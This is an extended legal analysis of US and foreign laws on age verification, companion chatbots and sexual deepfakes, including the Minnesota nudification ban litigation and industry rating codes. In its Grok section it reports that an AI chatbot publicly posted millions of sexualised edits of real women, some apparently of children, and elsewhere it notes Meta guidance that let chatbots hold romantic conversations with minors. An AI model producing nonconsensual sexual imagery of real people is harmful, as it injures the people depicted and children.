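A second Texas law requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must rate their apps for four age groups. The law covers chatbot apps, so a 17-year-old needs a parent's permission to install one.

Judge Robert Pitman blocked Texas's app age verification law in December 2025. He compared it to requiring every bookshop to check each customer's age at the door, and to get a parent's consent before a child could come in and again before the child could buy a book (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). He applied strict scrutiny because the law exempted certain apps by subject, such as those for emergency services and standardised tests. He distinguished *Paxton* because this law reached almost all apps, including news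 and education. Texas had no evidence that most of them caused harm, and children could still get the same content through a browser, according to *Verification Redux* (2026), a post on the Texas appeals blog 600 Camp.

In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit let the state enforce the law during the appeal. The judges reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because the user gives personal data in exchange. Rules on commercial speech get intermediate scrutiny at most, and Texas had probably shown a reasonable fit between the consent rule and the protection of children's data and safety. The judges cited *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* mainly for how intermediate scrutiny works, and did not rely on its point about obscenity for minors.

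The commercial argument is too broad, because a bookshop's catalogue and the box of a violent video game also propose a transaction. In *Brown*, the Court still applied strict scrutiny to a limit on selling such games. The Texas law restricts the download as well as the listing, and the download is what the teenager wants to read or use. The Fifth Circuit's order was provisional, and one of the three judges agreed with the result without joining the reasoning. On July 6 the Supreme Court refused, without comment, to block the law. The trade association that sued expected the appeal to be heard in early August.

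### Ohio and the other social media laws

Ohio requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can make a contract, such as accepting terms of service, with a social media site that children are likely to use. The site must confirm the consent by post or telephone, show the parent its moderation features, and refuse the child access without consent. The daily fine rises with time, so an operator that ignored the law for 100 days could owe up to $60,000 for the first 60 days, $150,000 for the next 30 and $100,000 for the last ten, a total of $310,000.

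A district judge struck the law down in April 2025. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*. Judge Clay accepted that the law was content-based, partly because it singles out sites whose subject matter, music or celebrities appeal to children. He applied strict scrutiny and found that the law survived it, which is rare.

Clay gave two main reasons why *Brown* did not decide the case. First, California had restricted particular ideas, whereas Ohio was concerned with the effects of using social media at all, such as lost sleep and depression. Second, Ohio had better evidence, including findings from the Surgeon General, while California had relied on flawed studies that showed small effects. He rejected the milder alternative of teaching parents about existing controls, because parents often don't know which platforms their children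 have joined.

Clay's argument is weak on evidence. He acknowledged that much of it shows only correlation, the same flaw that defeated California's law in *Brown*. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, objects that Clay never required the direct causal link that *Brown* demands. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, add that the Surgeon General admitted in the report to having no proof of causation and described real benefits for some teenagers. Clay's point that parents can't use controls on a service they have never heard of is harder to dismiss, and it is close to Breyer's dissent in *Playboy*.

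His reasoning on strict scrutiny carries less weight than the result suggests, because Judge Batchelder agreed only with the outcome and Judge Ritz dissented. The two judges in the majority did agree on who may sue. They held that NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, could not assert the rights of its members' young users, because the companies profit from the habits that Ohio wants to curb. Ritz thought the interests of the companies and the teenagers overlapped closely, and other courts have let NetChoice make such claims.

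This may be the most important part of the case for chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway allowed Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive speech. In the Sixth Circuit, a provider challenging a law about minors might not be allowed to make that argument. It would then have to rely on its own rights as an editor, which are weaker for most outputs. Teenagers could still sue, as two did in the Texas app-store case.

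The full court refused to rehear the Ohio case in August, as MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026) reported. Elsewhere the results are mixed:

- NetChoice has won against similar laws in Arkansas, Louisiana and Georgia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Court Orders Ohio Restrictions on Kids' Use of Social Media Restored* (2026).
- In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check and consent law while the case continued. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured it.
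- In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a law that keeps children under 14 off certain platforms. It applied intermediate scrutiny.
- In July 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel partly upheld a block on a Texas law that makes companies filter content for minors. The full court has agreed to reconsider, Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling* reported.
- The same month a judge let Nebraska enforce a rule that platforms give parents tools to monitor a child's messages. NetChoice appealed, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026).

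In mid-2025 FIRE listed nine states where judges had blocked such laws. Appeals courts have since sided with three of those states, Mississippi, Florida and Ohio, at least for now. The judges did so by treating a law as commercial or content-neutral, or by accepting the state's evidence, so they did not need to extend *Paxton* to lawful speech.

### What age checks did to traffic

Aylo, the company that owns Pornhub, has said its traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80 percent after it started checking ages there in 2023. In most other states that require age checks, it has blocked all visitors instead.

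*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), by David Lang, Zeve Sanderson and colleagues, compares Google searches in states that had adopted age-verification laws with those in a weighted mix of states that had not. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51 percent. Searches for a large rival that ignored the laws rose by 48 percent, and searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose by 24 percent. A similar shift followed in Britain, which began enforcing age checks for pornography in July 2025. *The Washington Post* examined the 90 sites most popular with British visitors and reported that traffic had grown at the 14 that had no checks.

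These figures don't show that the laws had no effect. The percentages start from different baselines, so they don't show that everyone who left Pornhub went somewhere else. People who search for a site also may not visit it, and none of the figures include users' ages. A 15-year-old who gave up and a 50-year-old who refused to upload a driving licence both count as one lost visitor, though the legislature wanted to keep out the 15-year-old, and losing the 50-year-old is Kagan's chilling effect. A survey of teenagers before and after a law took effect would be more useful than traffic data.

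How much migration to other sites matters in court depends on the level of scrutiny. The challengers in *Paxton* objected that children would find the same material on other sites, and the majority answered that a state need not solve the whole problem at once. Under strict scrutiny, migration could count heavily against a law, as the availability of foreign sites did against the Child Online Protection Act.

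### What the chatbot laws demand

California and New York were among the first states to regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner over many conversations.

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and applies to users of every age. Providers must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide. They must also remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a person.

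California's law took effect in January 2026 and also requires a suicide-prevention procedure. When a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. The governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he feared it would amount to a total ban.

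Neither law requires an age check, which weakens California's rules for known minors. A separate 2025 California law addresses this by requiring operating systems, starting in January 2027, to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age bracket to apps. The law relies on the age that person enters.

Two bills in Congress went further. The GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot providers to verify the age of every account holder and would bar minors from AI companions. It would also create fines of up to $100,000 for offering chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The CHAT Act, which Senator Husted introduced in September 2025, would require providers of companion chatbots to check users' ages, get a parent's consent for minors, and block sexually explicit conversations with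 them.

### Which chatbot rules resemble the Texas law

| Rule | Closest precedent | Test a court would probably apply |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of age before a chatbot produces sexual material that is obscene for minors | Texas's website law | Intermediate scrutiny, which the state should pass |
| Proof of age before anyone can use a general chatbot | Texas's app-store law | Strict scrutiny if a court agrees with Pitman; intermediate if it agrees with the Fifth Circuit |
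| A parent's consent before a minor can use a companion | Ohio's social media law | Strict scrutiny in most courts, with the result depending on evidence of harm |
| No companions for minors, even with a parent's consent | California's video game law | Strict scrutiny, which the state would probably fail |
| Reminders that the chatbot is not a person | None of the age-check cases | Depends on the rules for compelled statements |

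*Paxton* directly supports only the first rule. The CHAT Act's block on explicit conversations has nearly as much support, if its definition covers only what is obscene for minors. California's restriction on explicit pictures is less carefully drafted because it uses the federal definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from the CSAM statutes, which has no exception for material with serious value. But it applies only to known minors and does not restrict adults, so it has a good chance of surviving a court challenge.

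The GUARD Act's ban on companion chatbots would be the hardest to defend. California's video game law let parents buy the games for their children, and it still lost. Clay upheld Ohio's law because it involved parents, but the GUARD Act's ban overrules them. A government could argue, as Ohio did, that the harm comes from months of unsupervised use and not from any particular message, which describes companions fairly well. But the law would define a companion by the friendship or emotional intimacy that its words simulate, so a judge would have to read the conversation to know whether the law applied.

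Even the Texas model would need changes to fit a chatbot, because the one-third threshold depends on having a stock of material to count. A site with 1,000 videos, 400 of them explicit, is covered. A general chatbot that answers 10 million requests a day, 5 percent of them with explicit stories, produces 500,000 explicit items a day but falls well below the threshold. It is also unclear whether a court could apply the threshold to output that does not exist until someone asks for it. Lowering the threshold enough to cover the chatbot would require identity checks for people who want help with their tax returns, much like the bookshop in Pitman's comparison that must check every customer's age at the door.

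A legislature would do better to require proof of age only when a user tries to turn on explicit material, not for access to the whole site. That stays close to what the Court approved, and adults who never want such material never have to show an identity document.

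## Fake sexual images of real people: who is held liable

Age checks protect people who view sexual images, but not people depicted in them without consent, such as a teacher whose former pupil uses an image generator to turn her staff photograph into a realistic nude. Because these images injure a real, identifiable person who never took part, the state has a stronger reason to act than it had against sex lines or cable films. It still has to choose whether to hold liable the person who shares the image, the website that carries it, or the company whose software made it. State courts have mostly upheld laws against sharing. Congress shielded websites from liability in 1996 and gave them a new duty in 2025. Laws aimed at toolmakers are new, and the leading test is a lawsuit over Minnesota's ban on nudification.

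### People who share the pictures

Michael Casillas sent 44 people a video of his former girlfriend having sex with another man and posted it online. A Minnesota court sentenced him to nearly two years in prison, the Star Tribune reported. Simple Justice's *Minnesota Upholds Revenge Porn Statute, Overbreadth Be Damned* (2021) quotes the state's law, which made it a crime to "intentionally disseminate" such an image of an identifiable person.

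The Minnesota Court of Appeals threw out the conviction and the statute with it. The judges objected that the law did not require any intent to harm the victim, and that it convicted people who merely should have known that she did not consent. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v. Casillas* (2020), the justices unanimously reversed. They accepted that the law covered more than obscenity, applied strict scrutiny, and upheld it anyway. Several limits in the statute saved it:

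- The image had to show a sexual act or a person's intimate parts, and someone had to be able to identify the person.
- The defendant had to share it deliberately.
- He had to know, or have reason to know, that the person did not consent to the sharing.
- The person had to have had a reasonable expectation of privacy when he made or obtained the image.
- Seven exemptions covered such things as reports to the police, medical treatment, nudity in public and matters of public interest.

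The Media Coalition, on behalf of booksellers, publishers and press photographers, had told the court that this was not enough and that most states with such laws also require intent to harm. An Illinois case shows what that requirement would change. Bethany Austin found nude pictures of a neighbour among her fiancé's messages. After he told relatives that the break-up was her fault, she sent them a letter with the pictures enclosed. She wanted to defend herself, but the family still received the neighbour's pictures. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the state's law in 2019 under intermediate scrutiny. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Minnesota Revenge Porn Law Upheld* includes a passage of *Casillas* on the post-traumatic stress, anxiety and depression that victims suffer. Those injuries don't depend on the sender's motive, so the Minnesota court had a sound reason not to require intent to harm.

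The U.S. Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these laws, and they fit fakes imperfectly. A fake nude does not disclose anything private, because the body in it isn't the victim's. The harm is closer to defamation, but a caption admitting that the picture is fake would defeat most defamation claims and leave the victim nearly as humiliated. Legislators have therefore written separate offences. In 2023 Minnesota made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, forbids knowingly publishing a realistic fake of an identifiable adult online without consent. The prosecutor must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, that the person had not voluntarily exposed in public or commercially what the picture shows, and that the subject is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the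 picture shows a minor. The limits on the federal offence make it much like the statute in *Casillas*, so it should have similar prospects in a constitutional challenge.

Laws against sharing fake sexual images may not cover someone who makes them but doesn't share them. In February 2026, three women told Minnesota legislators that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual pictures or videos of them and dozens of others. For one of them, he used a family photo from her private Facebook account. CNBC had reported in 2025 that the women found no evidence that he shared the images, so those laws did not clearly apply to him.

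### What a host has to know

The law on intermediaries starts with *Smith v. California* (1959). A judge had sentenced Eleazar Smith, a Los Angeles bookseller, to 30 days in jail for stocking an obscene novel, *Sweeter Than Life*. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, and Justice Brennan explained why by comparing the shop with a grocery. A state can punish a grocer for selling bad food even if he didn't know it was bad. If that makes him overcautious, his customers lose nothing that the Constitution protects, whereas an overcautious bookseller deprives customers of lawful books.

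The Court did not decide exactly how much a bookseller must know. It said that a prosecutor need not produce a witness who saw the bookseller reading the book, because a jury can infer knowledge from the circumstances.

In 1991 a New York federal judge ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York state judge held that another service, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post, largely because the company tried to keep its message boards clean. These rulings made it safer for online services to do nothing than to moderate. In 1996 Congress responded with section 230, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The section does not limit federal criminal law. A year later the Fourth Circuit held that the protection lasts even after a victim complains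 to the service. A website therefore has more protection than a bookseller, who loses protection once he knows what he is selling.

Whether section 230 covers a company whose model makes the picture depends on who "provided" it. The statute treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. The Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that a website loses its immunity when it materially contributes to what is unlawful about the content. A nudification tool seems to do so every time it works, because the model generates the naked body that makes the picture harmful. The company's best argument is that the user chose the victim, uploaded the photo and typed the request, while the software only carried out the request, as a photo editor would. At a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI output goes beyond what section 230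 protects, though the Court did not decide the point. A website that only hosts a fake its user made elsewhere keeps its immunity.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform that mainly carries users' material must take down an intimate image, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. It must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had a year to set up a procedure, and the Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce the duty since May 19, 2026, with penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation.

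The TAKE IT DOWN Act respects the principle in *Smith* because a platform's duty begins only when somebody complains. Critics object to the removal rule because a platform has only 48 hours to investigate, and it may pay a large penalty for leaving up an unlawful picture but is not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith. Copyright law has had a removal procedure since 1998, but it lets the person who posted the material object and makes people who knowingly file false notices liable for damages, and the Act has neither safeguard. The Act's exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime and not to removal requests, so a politician could demand that a site delete a news photograph and the site would have little reason to refuse. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which has campaigned for laws against such images for years, supported the Act's criminal offence but opposed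 its removal rule. President Trump did not reassure critics when he told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

The removal rule also does little for a victim who doesn't know the picture exists, and it doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot generates for one user, who saves it on his phone.

### The Grok episode

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also answers users publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025 it added a feature that let people edit a picture posted on X by asking Grok. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in its replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 190 a minute, of which some 23,000 appeared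 to show children.

That estimate extrapolates from a sample, and "sexualised" includes bikini pictures and fictional people, so it indicates the scale of the problem but not how many images a nudification law would forbid. In January, xAI said it had adopted measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" (Levy and Ortutay 2026).

The company was hardly in the position of Smith's bookshop. Its own account was posting the pictures, in public, for days.

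### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota's House File 1606 passed by 197 votes to one, and the governor signed it on May 7, 2026. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" images with it or doing so on their behalf. To nudify is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that it belongs to them. Advertising such a service is also illegal. The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from a human creator, so it does not cover ordinary photo editing.

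The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for "each unlawful access, download, or use". A person shown in a picture can sue for up to three times her losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

xAI worked out that 100,000 covered images could cost it $50 billion. The multiplication is right, but $500,000 is a ceiling. At the rate estimated for January, Grok would have produced 100,000 sexualised images in under nine hours, though the law would not have covered all of them. The same figures help Minnesota show how much damage one tool can do, and help xAI show how little error the law allows.

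### *X.AI v. Ellison*

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, five days before the law took effect. The company said that its own rules already forbade nudifying real people and that it suspended users who tried. Its complaint, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, summarises it, was that liability depends only on whether a user managed to make a covered image, whatever the company knew or intended. xAI also argued that the law is content-based, that it forbids pictures made with the subject's consent, that it reaches pictures with no nudity in them, and that it has no exception for political, medical or artistic work. Laws against sharing, it said, would restrict less speech.

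The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes two threshold arguments. The first is that xAI cannot assert the rights of users whose conduct it prohibits and punishes with bans and even lawsuits. The Sixth Circuit used similar reasoning against the technology companies that challenged Ohio's social media law. The second is that xAI is not speaking when it offers a tool. Citing the code cases, the state argued that its law is content-neutral because it regulates what software can do.

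The code cases do not support treating Minnesota's law as content-neutral. The program in *Corley* unlocked a DVD whatever film was on it, but deciding whether Grok has nudified a person requires looking at which body parts the picture shows and how real they look. A court that follows the usual definition of a content-based law will probably apply strict scrutiny.

Minnesota's argument is stronger on why it needs the law. The alternatives xAI proposed all apply only after someone has made the picture, and often only after the victim has found it. More than half of victims do not know who did it, according to material the anti-violence group RAINN gave the legislature. The state compared relying on those laws to putting out buckets when it could fix the leak. It added that existing laws had not prevented the 70,000 reports xAI said it had made to the National Center for Missing and Exploited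 Children in 2026. That number also depends on how hard the company was looking, so it is weak evidence that the laws failed. The three women's testimony is better evidence, because prosecuting people who share images would not have reached a man who may have shared nothing.

The state was least convincing on the scope of the law. It said that satire is exempt because nobody would believe a satirical picture, but it also suggested that a satirist who wants a picture of a shirtless politician use Photoshop, where the fake would be easier to spot. It said that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, but a photograph can't show a patient how she might look after breast surgery. Minnesota's definition of an intimate part, found in its sexual assault laws, includes the inner thigh, and the state accepts in its brief that the law covers a fully dressed person whom software shows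 in a Speedo. On that reading, an online shop that lets customers see themselves in its swimwear is breaking the law and could owe $500,000 each time a customer tries something on.

Constantin reported that the Justice Department filed a statement on August 18 that took no side on the injunction but warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban, but neither ruling decided any First Amendment question. On July 31 he denied xAI an emergency order because it had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). On September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction. He found that the delay suggested a lack of irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", according to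 the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

That is unusual in a speech case, where the likelihood of winning tends to settle everything else. But the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court above him, had recently insisted on a separate look at irreparable harm even when a First Amendment claim is likely to succeed. It also didn't help xAI that, by the time Frank ruled, it had switched off the capability for Minnesota users and reported that it was moderating over 10 percent more of their image-editing prompts, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. The state could argue that compliance was easy, while xAI could argue that some of the extra refusals blocked lawful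 edits, though the figure does not separate those from the rest.

Frank also declined to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*). On October 2 the Eighth Circuit did suspend it, in one sentence and without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts ordinarily grant such an order only to a party with a serious case, so it is somewhat encouraging for xAI. But it is unclear which of xAI's arguments impressed the judges, or whether they merely disagreed with Frank about the delay. The order also may not protect other companies, because xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement only against itself.

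In early November, while the appeal was still pending, Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. No ruling was publicly known by early December.

### Minnesota's two laws compared

*Casillas* is the state's favourite precedent, and it shows how much the legislature left out the second time.

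| Element | The sharing law upheld in *Casillas* | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who shares the image | Whoever owns or controls the tool |
| Consent | Not a crime if the person consents to the sharing | Makes no difference |
| State of mind | Deliberate sharing, and at least reason to know that the person did not consent | None |
| Dissemination | Required | Not required; making the image is enough |
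| Privacy | The person must have had a reasonable expectation of it | Not mentioned, though the original image must not show the body part |
| Exemptions | Seven, including public interest and medical treatment | One, for tools that need human skill |
| Websites carrying other people's images | Exempt | Section 230 still applies |
| Maximum penalty | Prison | $500,000 for each use, plus damages |

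Minnesota's decision to leave out a dissemination requirement is defensible, since a picture can injure a woman even if it never leaves one man's laptop, and the toolmaker controls only the making of the picture. Leaving out consent is much harder to defend, because the state has nobody to protect when the subject wants the picture. Consent separated a crime from a private matter in *Casillas*, and Kosseff said in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that its absence was probably the most important difference from other laws on such images.

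State of mind is likely to be the main issue on appeal. HF 1606 imposes civil penalties and *Smith* was a criminal case, but the Supreme Court has extended its reasoning to civil law. In 1974 it held that states may not hold a publisher liable for defaming even a private person unless the publisher was at fault. Minnesota's reply is in effect that Grok is like food, which a grocer can be punished for selling without knowing it is bad, and not like a bookseller's book. That argument works for an app that advertises "Undress Any Girl You Want", a slogan RAINN quoted to legislators, since whoever runs the app knows what it does. It works badly for a general image editor whose filter fails once in 100,000 requests, because the provider could be sure of avoiding penalties only by no longer editing pictures of people.

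The lack of a fault requirement also matters procedurally. Under *Moody*, a company challenging a whole law must weigh its unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones, and Minnesota objected that xAI had offered no figures for lawful images. But the law lacks a fault requirement in every application, so xAI could argue that it doesn't need those figures.

HF 1606 forbids letting a user "download" software to nudify, so it might also reach a developer who publishes a general-purpose open-weight image model if other people later remove its safeguards. Running such a model at home takes some skill, but the exemption concerns skill in shaping the picture, not in installing the program. xAI switched off the feature for Minnesota, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do the same.

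### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union protect free expression without a First Amendment. Their judges may weigh it against a person's privacy and dignity, without requiring the state to prove that no milder rule would work. After the Grok episode, Britain brought into force an offence of creating or requesting a sexual image of an adult without consent. It also legislated against supplying tools designed to make such images.

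The European ban, which negotiators agreed in May 2026 as an amendment to the EU's AI Act, is closer to Minnesota's because it can reach a general-purpose product. It prohibits selling an AI system that is meant to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures against making them. The EU has more freedom to restrict speech than American legislatures do, yet its ban includes both consent and a form of fault. An American legislature could copy both. "Reasonable" is vaguer than a court would like in a criminal statute, but American juries already judge publishers by that standard when a private person sues for defamation.

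## Enforcement and industry codes in practice

xAI switched off Grok's undressing feature in Minnesota while it was still arguing in court that the state could not make it do so. Companies often change what they offer long before a judge decides anything, and the older media followed the same pattern. Several laws against sexual content survived in court, or never faced a challenge, and did little to reduce it. Private rules did more, though companies usually wrote them to avoid a law or to keep a bank.

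### Laws that stood and did little

The 1996 telecommunications law that contained the CDA also required new televisions with screens of 13 inches or more to include a V-chip, a device that blocks programmes by their rating. Congress gave the industry a year to devise ratings before the FCC could appoint a committee to recommend them. The networks wrote their own, with labels such as TV-14, and never challenged the law in court. By 2000, all new sets of that size had the chip.

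Few parents used the V-chip. In surveys by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research group, 15 percent of parents said in 2004 that they had ever used it, and 16 percent said so in 2007. In the 2004 survey, 39 percent had bought a new television since the chip became standard but did not think their set had one. The FCC later cited a study in which only 27 percent of mothers could work out how to program the chip.

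These figures are the best long-run evidence on whether parents will use a blocking tool if they have one, the question that divided Kennedy and Breyer in *Playboy*. They partly support both justices. Far more families used the V-chip than had asked for cable blocking, but most did not use it even after years of publicity. The chip was off by default, and parents had to find the right menu to turn it on. Most parents will probably not use a chatbot's parental settings either if those are off by default.

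Under Britain's Video Recordings Act 1984, shops could not sell or rent most videos until the British Board of Film Classification had watched and rated them, and only licensed sex shops could sell the most explicit. The board refused certificates to ordinary hard-core films until 2000, when it lost a court case over them, so for 16 years the Act restricted what shops could lawfully sell. A similar American law would have to satisfy *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required a film censor to go to court quickly and carry the burden of proof.

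In August 2009, officials preparing new rules for video games found that Britain had never notified the European Commission of the Video Recordings Act 1984, as a 1983 directive required. The Act had therefore been unenforceable for 25 years. Prosecutors dropped their pending cases, and Parliament passed the same law again in January 2010. In the meantime, large distributors kept submitting films and large shops kept checking ages. The trade had evidently adopted the certificates as its own practice, although the gap lasted only five months and the trade knew the law was coming back. The Act did not cover the foreign websites where many people were by then watching pornography.

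The American law FOSTA, signed in April 2018, did more damage to lawful services than to its target. It created a federal crime of running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases, and removed some of section 230's protection in trafficking cases. Its main target was the classified-advertising site Backpage, which federal agents seized under older laws five days before the president signed the bill. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had used the new offence in one case. Officials told the auditors that the trade had scattered to many sites, some abroad, which made evidence harder to collect.

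Lawful services reacted within days. Craigslist closed its personals section after the Senate vote, and Pounced.org, a small dating site for fans of animal costumes, shut down because it could not bear the risk. Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist in Oregon, lost the Craigslist page where he found most of his clients. He joined a constitutional challenge. The D.C. Circuit rejected it in 2023, reading the offence narrowly as a ban on aiding and abetting prostitution. That reading would have reassured Craigslist in 2018, but it came five years after the services closed.

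Like Craigslist, a provider facing a vague AI statute has to act on the text before a judge interprets it more narrowly.

### Film and game ratings

On the same day in April 1968, the Supreme Court upheld Sam Ginsberg's conviction and struck down a Dallas ordinance that let a city board decide which films were unsuitable for people under 16. The Court found the Dallas standard too vague but indicated that a clearer one might survive. The film studios expected such laws, and in November their trade association introduced its own ratings, which most cinemas agreed to enforce.

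The private rating system soon kept more from adults than the law did. The association had not registered its X rating as a trademark, so pornographers could give it to their own films. Many newspapers then refused to advertise any X film, and many cinemas refused to show one. *Midnight Cowboy* won the Oscar for best picture with an X, but few studios wanted to release X films. NC-17 replaced the X in 1990 and met much the same refusals. A director whose film no court would call obscene still had to cut it or lose most of the audience.

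The video game industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994, after Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on *Mortal Kombat* and *Night Trap* and proposed a federal commission that would step in if the industry did not rate its products. In 2005 the board found that *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* contained a hidden sex scene that players could unlock with a downloaded modification. It changed the rating from M (for players 17 and over) to Adults Only, and the big retailers immediately stopped selling the game. A prosecutor could not have removed the game from sale so quickly, and perhaps could not have done so at all.

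Ratings depend on shops to keep material from children, and there is unusually good evidence of how well shops do this. The Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied teenagers to buy restricted products and published how many succeeded.

| Product | Teenagers who could buy it in 2000 | In 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket to an R-rated film | 46% | 24% |
| M-rated game | 85% | 13% |

The ratings had barely changed over those years. Shops had trained their cashiers and programmed their tills to ask for identification, and the published results embarrassed those that had not. A retailer could adopt these checks with one decision at head office, whereas each household had to set up the V-chip itself.

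A working code also helps an industry in court. When the Supreme Court struck down California's video game law in 2011, Justice Scalia cited an earlier round of these tests as a reason to think the state did not need the law. But the state cannot simply adopt a private code as its law. In 1970 a federal court stopped Kenosha, Wisconsin, from punishing cinemas that admitted minors to films with restrictive ratings, because the city had handed the decision to a private body with no legal standards. A law making it an offence to violate a provider's own content policy would face the same objection.

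### Card networks and app stores

In December 2020 *The New York Times* published a column about videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for the site. Pornhub then removed every video from an unverified uploader, which was most of its library. The next year Mastercard began to require adult sites to hold proof of age and consent for everyone shown, and to review material before publishing it. Those rules applied to sites that accepted Mastercard in any country, including foreign sites that no state legislature could reach.

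Lawful sellers have less recourse against a payment company than against a government. In August 2021 OnlyFans, where many performers earn a living, announced that it would ban explicit material because its banks objected, then dropped the plan six days later when the banks relented. In July 2025, after a campaign by the Australian group Collective Shout, the game store Steam removed a number of sexual games and a smaller rival, itch.io, hid all its adult titles from search. Steam's owner, Valve, said payment processors had pointed to a Mastercard rule against material that is patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or demanded any restriction.

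That rule's wording resembles two parts of the *Miller* test but omits the third, the appeal to prurient interest. No jury applies it, and the sellers could not find out who had made the decision. As a private company, Mastercard doesn't have to show that a milder rule would have failed.

App stores have similar power over phones. Apple forbids pornographic apps. In November 2018 it removed Tumblr, a blogging service, after CSAM got past Tumblr's filters. Within weeks Tumblr banned nearly all explicit material, most of it lawful. Anyone can open an explicit website in the phone's browser, so Apple's rule affects what a company builds more than what a determined user can see.

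Payment rules have even reached open-weight models, which legislatures find hard to regulate. Civitai is a website where people share image models and small add-on files that teach a model to draw a particular person or style. In May 2025, under pressure from its card processor, it banned add-ons depicting real people. The news site 404 Media then found that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned files to another host, Hugging Face. The ban still made the files harder to find and probably deterred casual users.

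### Providers' rules on sexual content, 2025 and 2026

A provider's usage policy is a contract term that lists what customers may not do and lets the company close the accounts of customers who break the rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20 and replaced a version from October 2025, state that users who violate them may lose access. Most daily enforcement happens through training and filters, since most users never read the policy and learn of a rule when the model refuses a request.

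These rules have moved in both directions within months, with almost no help from statutes:

| Date | Company | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Published rules allowing erotica in limited contexts, such as medical or historical ones | Complaints that its models refused too much |
| August 2025 | xAI | Added a "Spicy" setting to its image and video generator | The company's own decision |
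| August 2025 | Meta | Deleted guidance that had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children | Questions from journalists |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Announced erotica for verified adults | The company's own decision |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | Ended open-ended chats for users under 18 | Lawsuits, and the GUARD Act |
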